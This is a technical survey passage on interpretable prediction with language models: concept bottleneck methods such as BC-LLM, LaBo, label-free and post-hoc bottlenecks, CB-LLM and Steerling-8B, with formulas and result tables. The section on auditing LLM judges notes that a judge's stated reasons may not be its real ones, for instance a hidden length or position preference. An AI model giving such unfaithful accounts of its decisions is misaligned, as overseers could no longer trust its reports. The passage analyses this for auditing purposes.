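Barlier and Skrlj (2026) report in *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* that showing the language model the predictor's errors mainly saves time. They had GPT-5.4 write about 90 features per round and a cheaper model score them, then kept at most ten. For a data set of crowdfunding projects, they showed GPT-5.4 pairs of projects that the current predictor had ranked in the wrong order. In one pair, the predictor gave "Smart Herb Garden—grow fresh herbs", which succeeded, a 35% chance of success,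 and gave "Revolutionary concept changes everything", which failed, a 62% chance.

In a control run, GPT-5.4 received the best features so far but not the errors. When it received errors, the search beat the control's 15-round result after 3 rounds on book reviews and 4 on crowdfunding. But the final advantage on book reviews was only 0.0052 in the area under the ROC curve (AUC).

### Replacing weak concepts: BC-LLM

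The Text Bottleneck Model never removes a concept once it has accepted it, and it returns a single list with no sign of how certain each entry is. Feng and Kothari's method, BC-LLM, addresses both problems. It uses a logistic model with a fixed number K of concepts, usually between 4 and 10:

p(y = 1 | x) = σ(θ₀ + θ₁φ₁(x) + … + θ_Kφ_K(x))

Here φₖ(x) is the language model's answer to question k about input x, and θₖ is its weight. The method treats the list of questions itself as unknown. It aims to sample many lists from a posterior distribution, so that each list appears roughly in proportion to its probability given the data.

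To start, the language model writes down key phrases for every input, a regression finds which phrases predict the label, and the language model turns those into K questions. The program then repeats these steps:

1. Drop one of the K concepts and set aside a random half of the data.
2. On the other half, find the key phrases that best predict what the remaining concepts miss. The language model sees these phrases and proposes ten replacement questions, with a probability for each.
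3. Have the language model answer the new questions for every input.
4. Draw one of the candidates, favouring those that predict well, and either accept it or restore the old concept, depending on how well each explains the half set aside.

In the simplest version, with one candidate, the probability of accepting it is

α = min(1, p(held-out labels | new list) / p(held-out labels | old list))

Each p is the probability that the model assigns to the true labels in the half set aside, after learning its weights from the other half. Suppose the logarithm of this probability is −208 with the old concept and −210 with the new one. The ratio is e⁻², so the program accepts the new concept about 14% of the time. If the new value were −205, it would always accept. Occasionally accepting a slightly worse concept keeps the search from getting stuck and allows two concepts that predict almost equally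 well to both appear among the collected lists.

The program goes through all K positions about five times. The first pass simply takes the best candidate. The program keeps the last 20 lists and averages their predictions.

Splitting the data guards against bad proposals. If the language model were shown no data, most of its suggestions would be irrelevant, and scoring them would waste calls. If it were shown all the data and the program treated its proposals as samples from the posterior, the acceptance probability would always be 1, so bad proposals would never be rejected. With the split, a concept that fits a quirk of one half is tested on the other. But the split can't detect a score that measures something other than the concept it is named for. If the language model answers "Does the patient have a complex history?" based on the length of the note, and long notes predict readmission,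 the concept will predict well on both halves.

Feng and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, the lists which the procedure visits in the long run concentrate on the best one, even if the language model's stated probabilities are inconsistent. The proof needs strong assumptions:

- There is exactly one best list, apart from the order of its entries, and it beats every other list by a fixed margin.
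- No concept duplicates another or a combination of others, which rules out having both "hypertension" and "high blood pressure" among the possible questions.
- Whatever the other K−1 concepts are, some missing member of the best list is the most useful addition, and the language model proposes it with at least some fixed probability.

"Best" here means best at predicting the label from the language model's own answers. The guarantee also applies to an endless run, but the experiments used about five passes.

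The first experiment used the bird photographs from Koh and colleagues' work, divided into 37 tasks, each of which was to tell apart species in the same family. GPT-4o mini proposed and scored the concepts without being told that the labels were species. The hospital experiment added four concepts from the discharge notes to an existing model that used lab values and similar data to predict whether heart failure patients would be readmitted.

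| Method | Bird species, share right | Readmission, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BC-LLM | 68.0% | 0.64 |
| Language model proposes concepts once, from key phrases | 64.0% | 0.59 |
| Language model adds concepts after seeing errors | 53.8% | 0.59 |
| Attributes chosen and labelled by people | 65.8% | not tested |
| ResNet-50 with only its last layer retrained | 66.4% | not tested |

BC-LLM comes first on both tasks, but the margins of error are wide, at 61% to 75% on birds and 0.58 to 0.70 on readmission. The original hospital model scored 0.60 on readmission. The poor result for learning from errors on birds depends partly on the language model, since the same method reached 64.0% with Claude 3.5 Haiku, against 66.5% for BC-LLM. Using the data clearly helped, since a list of 370 bird concepts that a language model had written for an earlier system gave only 55.5%.

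The text experiment tested whether BC-LLM finds the right concepts. It used real hospital notes with artificial labels generated from five facts about each patient: alcohol use, smoking, drug use, unemployment and retirement. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted as well as a model given the five true questions. It kept several versions of the smoking question, which is reasonable because the versions' answers hardly differed.

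Four clinicians rated the readmission concepts for relevance from 1 to 3 without knowing which method had produced them. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, and no other method's averaged more than 2.1. The clinicians saw possible interventions in some of them, such as making sure follow-up appointments are scheduled. But patients with scheduled appointments may differ in other ways, such as having a family member who organises their care. The hospital would have to try the intervention to learn whether it prevents readmissions.

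### Comparing inputs in pairs

A language model that reads a whole data set at once may overlook features. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) instead uses a language model as a judge to compare two items at a time. The judge describes how the items differ and identifies which has more of each quality. A second language model call groups the differently worded qualities into shared features. The method needs no labels.

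A statistical model then turns these scattered remarks into a score for every item on every feature. Let Δ be the difference between the first and second item's scores on a feature. The model has two parts:

p(judge mentions the feature) = σ(log(2 cosh Δ) + γ)

p(judge favours the first item, if it mentions the feature) = σ(Δ + β)

The term log(2 cosh Δ) is a smooth version of the size of Δ, γ measures how readily the judge mentions this feature, and β measures its bias towards whichever item comes first. If γ = −3 and β = 0.5, the judge mentions the feature 27% of the time for two items that differ by Δ = 2, and when it does, it favours the first item 92% of the time. For two equal items, these figures are 9% and 62%. So if a judge rarely mentions a feature when comparing two items, this is evidence that the items are similar on that feature. The last step removes features whose scores are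 too uncertain.

To test whether the method finds the right features, Arnaudo and colleagues had a language model write 200 cover letters for a security engineering job. They varied 16 relevant qualities across the letters, such as years of experience and knowledge of Python. They compared the method with a direct call, in which GPT-5.4 read all 200 letters and listed the features, and a cheaper model scored them.

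| Method | Planted qualities found, of 16 | Reported features that track exactly one | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs and statistical model | 16 | 16 of 21 | $3.45 |
| Direct call to GPT-5.4 | 13 | 13 of 21 | $0.26 |
| Several calls, each on a random part of the letters | 12 | 11 of 23 | $2.35 |
| Pairs, but a language model scores the features | 15 | 13 of 32 | $3.67 |

The direct method stayed at 13 even when it scored every letter several times to use an equal budget, so GPT-5.4 had failed to notice the other three qualities. The last row suggests that comparing pairs accounts for most of the improvement in finding qualities, while the statistical model mainly gives a cleaner list. These numbers come from a single run. The test was also easier than real data, because the researchers varied the planted qualities almost independently, whereas experience, education and prestigious employers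 tend to go together in real applications.

On real data, the advantage is hard to see. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, users post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. The task was to identify which of two replies to the same post had changed the user's mind. The 29 features from pairwise comparison, such as "concrete illustrations" and "confrontational tone", gave 62.6% accuracy on 800 pairs. An older set of 3,205 hand-built features gave 63.8%, embeddings 61.6%, features that GPT-5.4 wrote without seeing any posts 61.3%, and the length of the reply alone 59.3%. The margins of error, about three points either way, are too wide to rank these methods. The 16 features that passed the uncertainty filter reached 62.1% and are much easier to inspect than the 3,205 hand-built ones.

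### Auditing a language model's decisions

The same approach can describe what a language model rewards when it acts as a judge. For this use, the judge first picks the better of two essays and then lists the qualities on which the winner is ahead. The statistical model assumes that the overall decision depends on the sum of the differences:

p(first essay wins) = σ(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K + β)

Arnaudo and colleagues measure a feature's importance by the spread of its scores. For example, if a judge's scores for "vocabulary" vary widely between essays, vocabulary can decide many comparisons.

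They audited four judges, one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, on 100 essays by English learners and 100 persuasive essays, with 2,000 comparisons per set. The judges largely cited the same qualities but weighted them differently. On the persuasive essays, the importance of thesis control was nearly the same for all four, between 0.94 and 1.01, while that of sentence control ranged from 0.82 to 2.11. The total scores agreed well with human graders, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.92 for the learners' essays and 0.77 to 0.86 for the persuasive ones. Some judges strongly favoured the essay in one position in the prompt, which an overseer would want to know before using them.

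The audit relies on the reasons the judge gives after deciding, which may not be the real ones. For instance, the prompt told the judges not to count length as a quality. If a judge favoured longer essays anyway, it would never cite length, and the statistical model would attribute the preference to qualities that longer essays tend to have, such as developed arguments. An overseer could test for this by padding an essay without improving it and checking whether it starts to win.

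One can also ignore the stated reasons and look for concepts that predict the decisions. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) does this by replacing the true labels in a data set with the language model's predictions before searching for concepts. The concepts then describe the model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

### When several concept sets predict equally well

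A feature that passes all these tests predicts the label, but a different feature might have predicted it just as well. Suppose that in a phishing filter's training emails, time pressure and requests to click a link nearly always occur together. A filter that uses only time pressure and one that uses only link requests will make almost the same predictions on similar emails. But they will make different predictions on "Please send me your timesheet by five today", which applies time pressure but has no link. Someone who looked at only one filter might also wrongly conclude that its feature is what distinguishes phishing from other email.

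*Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez, 2022) studies the problem with an artificial data set of six clusters of points in a plane. There are 15 possible yes/no concepts, each a straight line with clusters on either side. Three concepts are enough to classify every point, and seven different sets of concepts do so. Ordinary training returns one of these sets without showing that the others exist.

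They therefore show an expert several sets of concepts and let the expert choose. The program samples many models, discards the inaccurate ones and picks 20 that differ as much as possible. With the best measures of difference, this found six of the seven sets. Clustering similar models and taking one model from each cluster found only one set. An expert who likes one concept can also fix it and ask for others that complete the set. In intensive care patients' vital signs, the method recovered four of the five warning thresholds that Brown and colleagues had used to define the label, but missed the one for blood pressure. But the concepts it finds have no names, so the expert has to recognise them. Having a language model propose concepts as questions removes that difficulty.

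The same problem appears in real hospital data. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes HACHI, a system that adds clinicians to a search based on BC-LLM. One team used it to predict from emergency room notes which children with a head injury had a brain injury. After each round, the team reviewed a model with five concepts and changed the instructions or the data. The models from the second and third rounds both reached an AUC of 0.90, but the only concept they shared was loss of consciousness. One also used convulsions, altered mental status, intact cranial nerves and a normal coma score, while the other used a history of mild brain injury, swelling at the back of the head, changes in vision and intact memory.

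The clinicians also found problems that could not be seen from the models' accuracy. The first model had the highest AUC, 0.92, but one of its concepts was "brain bleed", which doctors usually learn about from the scan that the model was supposed to help them decide whether to order. Many of the children had come from other hospitals already diagnosed. Another concept was whether the note mentioned the coma scale at all, which describes how staff write notes rather than the child's condition.

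In a second project, on kidney injury after surgery, the first model used only the patient's characteristics and had an AUC of 0.60. The team noted that the type of operation often matters more and told the language model to consider it too. With this and other changes to the instructions, the AUC rose to 0.70, and a third round raised it to 0.73. On patients from a later period, the final model had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.67 for a list of 30 risk factors that a medical AI tool gave in response to a single request. Each round took the team one to two hours. These results come from past records at one institution, and the clinicians were among the paper's authors, so other teams may do less well.

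An expert's preference is still not evidence that a concept causes the outcome. In the second round on head injuries, a normal coma score raised the predicted risk, which surprised the clinicians. In response, the team rejected any concept whose weight had the opposite sign to the one the language model predicted on medical grounds. The resulting model is easier to accept, but it can no longer show that an expected sign was wrong.

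*Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains ten image bottlenecks together on one backbone and penalises them for giving similar concept scores. All ten stay within about 1.5 percentage points of a reference model on both concepts and labels. On animal photographs, the models' ten most important concepts included 59 different concepts in total, compared with 43 for ten models that differed only in their random starting point. To recognise a beaver, one model relied partly on chewing teeth and small size, and another mostly on the absence of hands.

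Choosing among several models carries a risk. On photographs of celebrities, the ten models were about equally accurate, but the gap between groups in how often they correctly answered yes ranged from 0.001 to 0.059. Feng, Zhang and colleagues describe the fairest model as a free improvement, but the smallest of ten measured gaps is partly luck. A company could also use the same freedom to present whichever model has the most respectable list of concepts. The researchers recommend fixing the selection criteria in advance, applying them to held-out data, and reporting all the models alongside the chosen one.

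## Concepts written by a language model and scored by embedding similarity

Asking a language model about every concept for every input takes a long time on a large data set. DBpedia, a data set of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, has 560,000 training texts. With 476 concepts, a system would need 266,560,000 answers before it could fit its label predictor. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) found that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 needed 8.8 hours to label 1,000 of the texts. At that speed, the whole set would take about 200 days.

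Another approach needs less compute because it uses the language model only to write the list of concepts. An embedding model embeds every text and every concept, and a text's score for a concept is the similarity between their embeddings. On DBpedia, this takes 560,476 model runs, one per text and one per concept, instead of the 267 million needed to run a model on every text-concept pair. Each comparison between embeddings takes only a few hundred multiplications. Sun and colleagues scored all of DBpedia this way in 1.7 hours.

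### Similarity as a concept score

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers, a and b, point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two lists' Euclidean lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A list compared with itself gives 1, lists at right angles such as (3, 4) and (−4, 3) give 0, and lists pointing in opposite directions give −1.

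With images, the system has to compare a picture with a phrase. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce lists of numbers of the same length. OpenAI trained the two encoders together on captioned images to place each image closer to its own caption than to the captions of other images. As a result, a photograph of a woodpecker tends to lie fairly close to the phrase "a red head", although nobody labelled photographs for red heads.

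Embedding similarity is a cruder measure than a language model's answer to a direct question, because an embedding mostly reflects a text's topic. Adding "not" to a text may hardly change its similarity score, as with word counts, but a language model can take the "not" into account when it answers.

### LaBo

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) describes LaBo, an image classifier built on CLIP similarities. For about 20 cents per class, GPT-3 wrote 500 sentences in response to five prompts about the class's appearance, colour, pattern and shape. A smaller model cut the sentences into short concepts, so that "The hen is brown and has a white chest" became "brown" and "white chest". The program also removed class names, because "hen" would not explain why an image was classified as "hen".

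This leaves far too many concepts. To choose a set C from all the candidates S for a class, LaBo maximises

F(C) = α × Σ D(c) + β × Σ max cos(s, c)

The first sum adds up D(c) over the chosen concepts, where D(c) is higher for concepts that discriminate better between classes. To compute D(c), the program takes the concept's average similarity to the training images of each class and converts these averages into shares p that add up to 1. D(c) is the sum of p × log p over the classes. With three classes, a concept with shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gets −0.64, while one with equal shares gets −1.10, so the program is more likely to choose the first.

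The second sum is higher when the chosen concepts are varied. It adds up the similarity between each candidate s and the chosen concept closest to it. If the list for badgers already includes "black-and-white striped fur", a second phrase about stripes adds almost nothing, while "short legs" adds more. The program builds the list greedily, at each step adding the concept that raises F most. Each addition raises F less as the list grows, and for functions with this property, the value of F that the greedy method reaches is provably within a constant factor of the best possible.

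LaBo keeps 50 concepts per class by default. A linear layer then predicts the class from the CLIP similarities. Each concept's weight starts out higher for the class that GPT-3 wrote it for. Yang and colleagues compared LaBo with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's image features. The table gives the average accuracy in percent on 11 data sets, which range from common objects to aircraft and skin lesions.

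| Labelled images per class | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 63.4 | 68.1 | 72.1 | 76.2 | 79.1 | 85.7 |
| Linear probe | 51.7 | 65.1 | 72.3 | 77.4 | 81.5 | 87.4 |

With one image per class, GPT-3's descriptions of what things look like make up for the missing examples. With all the training data, LaBo averages 1.7 points below the probe. On the 200 bird species, LaBo reaches 81.9% with 10,000 concepts, and the probe reaches 84.5%. On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, LaBo reaches 84.0% with 50,000 concepts, and the probe reaches 83.9%.

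With plenty of training data, the quality of the concepts hardly affects accuracy. On all of ImageNet, concepts from the smallest GPT-3 model gave the same accuracy, 84.0%, as concepts from the largest. Picking concepts at random lowered average accuracy over the 11 data sets by only 0.7 points.

Some of the concepts that LaBo weighted most heavily describe things a photograph can't show, such as "named after the city of barberton" for one kind of daisy and "generally not painful" for one skin lesion. LaBo still classified 99.4% of the flowers correctly. CLIP's similarity scores for these phrases evidently carry information about the class, but the score for "generally not painful" can't be measuring pain. Later audits examined how often such scores match the concepts they are named for.

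### Label-free concept bottleneck models

LaBo uses CLIP's similarities as its scores, so its backbone has to be CLIP. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) convert any trained image network into a concept bottleneck model and use CLIP only during training, to provide surrogate labels.

GPT-3 again writes the concepts. Given three prompts for each class, it lists the most important features for recognising the class, the things most often seen around it, and its broader categories. The second prompt produces concepts such as "a gas station" for cars, which may help accuracy but describe the background rather than the object. The researchers used only the first prompt for the bird classes.

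GPT-3 gave much better concepts for rare names than ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge that an earlier method used. Accuracy on the birds was 2.2% with concepts from ConceptNet, because the database had nothing useful on species such as the groove-billed ani.

Five filters then shorten the list. In one run on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, they reduced it from 177 concepts to 142:

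1. Delete concepts longer than 30 characters (174 left).
2. Delete concepts whose text embedding has a similarity above 0.85 to a class name, such as "a car" for the class "automobile" (164 left).
3. Delete near-duplicates, with a similarity above 0.9, such as "4 wheels" when the list already has "four wheels" (154 left).
4. Delete concepts that CLIP doesn't find in the training images, such as "passengers" (147 left).
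5. After training the concept layer, delete concepts that it failed to learn, such as "a coffee mug" (142 left).

For the fourth filter, the program averages a concept's similarity to its five best-matching images and requires an average of at least 0.25 to 0.28, depending on the data set. So even a good match between an image and a concept scores far below 1, and a single CLIP similarity is hard to interpret without comparing it with the scores of other images.

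The filters barely changed accuracy but made the explanations much better. Without them, the three concepts with the largest weights for "automobile" were "cars", "car" and "a car".

The concept layer multiplies the backbone's embedding by a matrix of learned weights to produce one number per concept. Training adjusts the weights so that each number rises and falls with CLIP's similarity for that concept. Let q be the list of a concept's outputs for all training images and p the list of CLIP's similarities for the same images. The program rescales both lists to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, giving q̄ and p̄, cubes every entry, and maximises

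sim(p, q) = cos(p̄³, q̄³)

The cube makes the strongest matches count most. An image three standard deviations above the mean gets a value of 27, compared with 1 for an image one standard deviation above it. The fifth filter removes concepts with a similarity below 0.45 on held-out images. Oikarinen and colleagues chose this threshold by hand, and it is low enough that a concept can pass even if its scores differ from CLIP's on many images.

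Finally, a linear layer learns to predict the class from the concept scores, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero and leaves 25 to 35 concepts per class. The table also shows accuracy, in percent, without the penalty.

| Data set | Classes | Concepts | With penalty | Without penalty | Standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 128 | 86.4 | 87.5 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 824 | 65.1 | 67.9 | 70.1 |
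| Birds | 200 | 211 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 76.7 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 365 | 2,202 | 43.7 | 48.3 | 48.6 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 4,505 | 72.0 | 74.1 | 76.1 |

The models with the penalty lose between two and five points. On every data set except the birds, roughly half or more of this loss comes from the penalty rather than the concepts. But the penalty makes the predictions readable. In an example without it, the ten largest contributions explained almost none of the prediction, because thousands of small ones made up the rest.

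The explanations also depend on chance. When the researchers had GPT-3 write the ImageNet list again, accuracy stayed at 71.9%, but the bottleneck model explained the same images with different concepts and weights.

Oikarinen and colleagues advise against the method where CLIP is weak and human concept labels exist, as in medicine. An alternative is to replace CLIP with a specialised model. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a similar procedure for a set of chest x-rays without concept labels, in which GPT-4o writes the concepts and a version of CLIP trained on medical images scores them. A clustering step then divides each concept's similarity scores into "present" and "absent". This gives the yes/no values that a doctor would expect, but the cutoff depends on the images in the data set, not on a medical standard.

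### How many concepts to keep

For the same 200 bird species, LaBo uses 10,000 concepts, the label-free method uses 211, and a third system uses 32. Jiang, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that a sensible number lies between log₂ n and the embedding length, where n is the number of classes. The lower limit holds for yes/no concepts because seven of them can distinguish at most 2⁷ = 128 classes, so 200 species need at least eight.

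The upper limit matters more for interpretability. The version of CLIP that Jiang and colleagues used produces embeddings of 512 numbers. Each similarity is a weighted sum of these numbers, so the scores for 512 sufficiently different phrases give enough equations to recover the whole embedding. A linear layer on the scores can then compute anything that a linear layer on the embedding can, whatever the phrases mean. In their tests, 512 random words gave high accuracy. A bottleneck with 10,000 concepts is far above this limit.

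Their own method lets GPT-4o revise the list after seeing how it performs:

1. GPT-4o suggests visual features for each class, and a selection algorithm picks about one per class.
2. A small model trains on 16 images per class and records which classes each concept supports.
3. The program deletes concepts that support no class, and keeps only one of any two that support the same classes to nearly the same degree.
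4. If a class has no concept left, or has exactly the same concepts as another class, GPT-4o suggests more for it.

The loop stops when every class has its own combination. On CIFAR-10, this took four rounds and left nine concepts. Across the data sets, the method ended with about one concept per class. It was 6.2 points more accurate than LaBo with the same number of concepts, 1.4 points more accurate than the label-free method, and 3.5 points less accurate than a linear probe.

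These comparisons make the method look better than it is, because it puts the class name back into the score. To judge whether a photograph shows a cardinal, the method compares the picture with a text that contains both the word "cardinal" and the concept. CLIP can often recognise a cardinal from the name alone, so the concept may contribute little. LaBo and the label-free method remove class names to prevent this.

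As a safeguard, the researchers have GPT-4o decide which concepts can't apply to a class, and the classifier then ignores any positive score for those pairs. On CIFAR-100 this lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 74.6% but raised an interpretability score from 39.6% to 79.3%. GPT-4-turbo computed that score by answering multiple-choice questions about whether the concepts fit the class. Since GPT-4o had already removed the pairs it considered wrong, the score partly measures agreement between two OpenAI models.

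### Concept bottlenecks for large text collections

Sun and colleagues brought the label-free approach to text with CB-LLM, which they build in five steps:

1. ChatGPT writes a list of concepts for each class, such as "good breakfast options" for positive restaurant reviews.
2. A sentence-embedding model scores every training text on every concept by similarity.
3. A correction step sets a score to zero if it is negative or if the concept belongs to a different class from the text.
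4. A language model such as RoBERTa, with a concept layer on top, learns to reproduce the corrected scores.
5. A sparse linear layer learns to predict the class from the concept layer's outputs, after the program has replaced negative values with zero.

Once trained, the model computes all the scores in one pass through its concept layer, so it no longer needs ChatGPT or the embedding model. Benara and colleagues' small network also answered all its yes/no questions in one pass, but it learned from a language model's answers.

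For comparison, the researchers built a simplified version of the Text Bottleneck Model in which Llama 3 labelled the concepts. They limited it to 1,000 texts per data set because of the cost. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News topics | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 208 | 248 | 216 | 476 |
| CB-LLM without correction | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
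| CB-LLM with correction | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| Concepts labelled by Llama 3 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |

With the correction, CB-LLM scores within about half a point of an ordinary fine-tuned network. Without the correction, it does worse than the Llama 3 version on three of the four data sets, although the paper says it does significantly better. It does better on all four when GPT-2 replaces RoBERTa. Querying a language model can thus give more informative scores, even from 1,000 texts, but it takes far more compute per text.

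The correction is a problem because it uses the true label. Suppose a customer writes, "The breakfast was excellent, but they lost our order twice and overcharged us," and gives a bad rating. "Good breakfast options" belongs to the positive class, so the correction sets its score to zero, and the concept layer learns that this review doesn't praise the breakfast. The correction does the same to every positive-class concept in every negative review. The concept layer therefore learns to predict the class and spread that prediction over a hundred or so named concepts. This leakage is built into the method and probably explains much of the gain in accuracy.

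The researchers also extended CB-LLM to text generation. A list of concepts can't contain everything needed to choose the next word, so they added a residual beside the concept layer. To keep the model from bypassing the concept layer, they trained a classifier to detect the concepts in the residual and trained the residual to make the classifier fail.

They tested it by setting one concept to a high value and the others to zero, then checking whether the generated text matched the high concept. With the four news topics as concepts, the text matched 85% of the time, compared with 52% without the extra training. Fluency varied by dataset, as measured by perplexity, which is lower for text that another language model can predict more easily. Perplexity was 13.0 on Yelp reviews, against 6.6 for an ordinary fine-tuned model, but slightly better than the ordinary model's on DBpedia. In a chatbot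 with concepts for harmless and toxic replies, a user could turn up either one, so the control can make the model safer or more harmful.

### Concept layers inside language models

More recent systems place concepts inside the language model. *Gated Concept Adapters* describes small modules that read the output of several layers of a network such as RoBERTa. Each module computes a set of values for every word and multiplies them by learned gates between 0 and 1, which can reduce a value for one word and keep it for another. The module then takes a weighted average of the values across the words in the text, and the classifier predicts only from these averages.

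Training learns the values from the class labels and penalizes overlap between them, without a list of concepts written in advance. Afterwards, two language models propose names for each value based on the phrases that activate it most, and a third selects one. The names can't affect the predictions, so each is a guess about what the value means.

The loss in accuracy depends on the task. On the four news topics, the concept model was right 94.4% of the time and RoBERTa 94.8%. On 28 emotions, the concept model's macro-F1 was 0.459 and RoBERTa's was 0.523, and most of the gap came from rare emotions. Fine-tuning RoBERTa first and adding the concepts afterwards raised the concept model's macro-F1 to 0.509.

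On the news data, a measure of how closely concepts align with the classes was 0.82 for CB-LLM and 0.51 for the gated model. CB-LLM's correction step would be expected to produce a high value, so the higher score may not mean that its concepts are better.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, went further and trained a general language model with a concept layer from the start. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters, of which the concept layer takes up 4%. Its score for each possible next word y is a sum:

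score(y) = φ₁(y) + φ₂(y) + … + φₙ(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ₁(y) is the contribution of the first concept, and ρ(y) is the contribution of a residual, which the model reports separately.

Training such a model requires concept labels for a lot of text. The researchers had a system extract hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merge the tags into about 33,000 concepts. They then trained an annotator that labelled more than a trillion tokens.

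To measure how the concept layer affects performance, they trained models with and without it across a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer caused a small loss that stayed the same at every scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That gap reflects both the concepts and the smaller amount of training, so the paired models are better evidence of how much interpretability reduces performance.

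The sum is exact by construction, but the names of its values can still be wrong. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a value called "sports" that also encodes gender, which a reader of the sum would not notice.

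## Turning a trained network into a concept bottleneck afterwards

Training Steerling-8B required concept labels for more than a trillion tokens. Many organisations already have an accurate classifier whose training data has no concept labels. A hospital, for example, might have a network that learned to separate malignant from benign skin lesions using photographs labelled only with a diagnosis. A post-hoc conversion keeps this network as its backbone and can define the concepts with examples from another image collection, so nobody has to relabel the original photographs.

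The label-free method also leaves the backbone unchanged, but it needs CLIP to score every training image on every concept. The method in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) needs only one direction in the embedding for each concept.

### A direction for each concept

The conversion has three steps:

1. For each concept, collect 50 images that show it and 50 that don't, and compute their embeddings. A linear support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups, finds the boundary between them. The concept's direction c is the line at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the images that show the concept.
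2. Score every training image x on every concept i by projecting its embedding f(x) onto the concept's direction:

   scoreᵢ = (f(x) · cᵢ) / ‖cᵢ‖²

3. Fit a linear label predictor on the scores, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers and the direction for "stripes" is c = (2, 1), so ‖c‖² = 2² + 1² = 5. An image with the embedding (3, 4) scores (3 × 2 + 4 × 1) / 5 = 2, which means its embedding is two copies of c, (4, 2), plus a remainder, (−1, 2), at right angles to c. An image with the embedding (5, 0) also scores (5 × 2 + 0 × 1) / 5 = 2, so their stripes scores don't distinguish the two images for the label predictor. Adding "grass" to the list, with the direction (0, 1), does distinguish them, because the first image scores 4 on it and the second scores 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so a short list of concepts discards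 most of what the backbone computed.

When the backbone is CLIP, the designer can skip the example images and use the text embedding of the word "stripes" as c. The score is then CLIP's similarity between the image and the word, on a different scale. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the phrases for their concepts from ConceptNet.

Either way, the quality of the direction depends on its source. If all 50 pictures of stripes showed zebras on grass, the direction would partly represent grass. The researchers warn that a concept data set can carry biases into the model.

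### What the first conversions cost in accuracy

The 2022 results cover six tasks, and a perfect score on each is 1. The table gives accuracy for CIFAR and the birds, mean average precision for the everyday scenes, and the area under the ROC curve for the skin lesions.

| Task | Original model | Concepts from example images | Concepts from text | Example images plus residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
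| CIFAR-10 | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.833 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.600 | 0.680 |
| Objects in everyday scenes | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.755 | 0.768 |
| Bird species | 0.612 | 0.588 | not tested | 0.610 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 0.963 | 0.947 | not tested | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 0.821 | 0.736 | not tested | 0.801 |

The method works best on the first skin-lesion task, where eight concepts from a separate dermatology data set were enough to come within 0.016 of the original network's score. The largest weights for malignant lesions were on blue-whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks, which dermatologists also look for. On the second skin-lesion task, the score fell from 0.821 to 0.736, which contradicts the paper's claim that the eight concepts match the original model there too.

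On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by 18 points. The 170 concepts were too coarse to separate 100 classes. They came from a general collection that includes objects such as "dog", settings such as "snow" and image qualities such as "blurriness".

Text concepts recovered 8 of the 18 points. Part of that gain may come from having more concepts, since ConceptNet supplied 527 phrases, three times as many as the labelled set, and even random directions carry some information about the embedding. CLIP represents "red" and "thorns" well but is unreliable on specialised terms such as "blue-whitish veil", so a hospital would still need example images.

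The bird task was the only one where the researchers could also train an ordinary concept bottleneck on the same frozen backbone. The ordinary bottleneck needed about 20 times as many concept labels as the post-hoc version to reach the same accuracy. With concept labels on all the training images, it did better than the post-hoc version, with an accuracy of 0.629 against 0.588.

### Adding a residual

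To win back the lost accuracy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed a hybrid. They first fit the bottleneck as before and freeze it. They then fit a residual, a second linear model that works directly on the embedding, to correct the bottleneck's mistakes:

prediction = w · scores + r · f(x) + constant

Here w holds the frozen concept weights and r the residual's weights. Because the concept weights are fitted first, the concepts account for as much of the label as they can before the residual adds anything. Adding the residual raises accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 0.520 to 0.680, or to 0.691 with text concepts. The designer can drop the residual at any time to get the plain bottleneck back.

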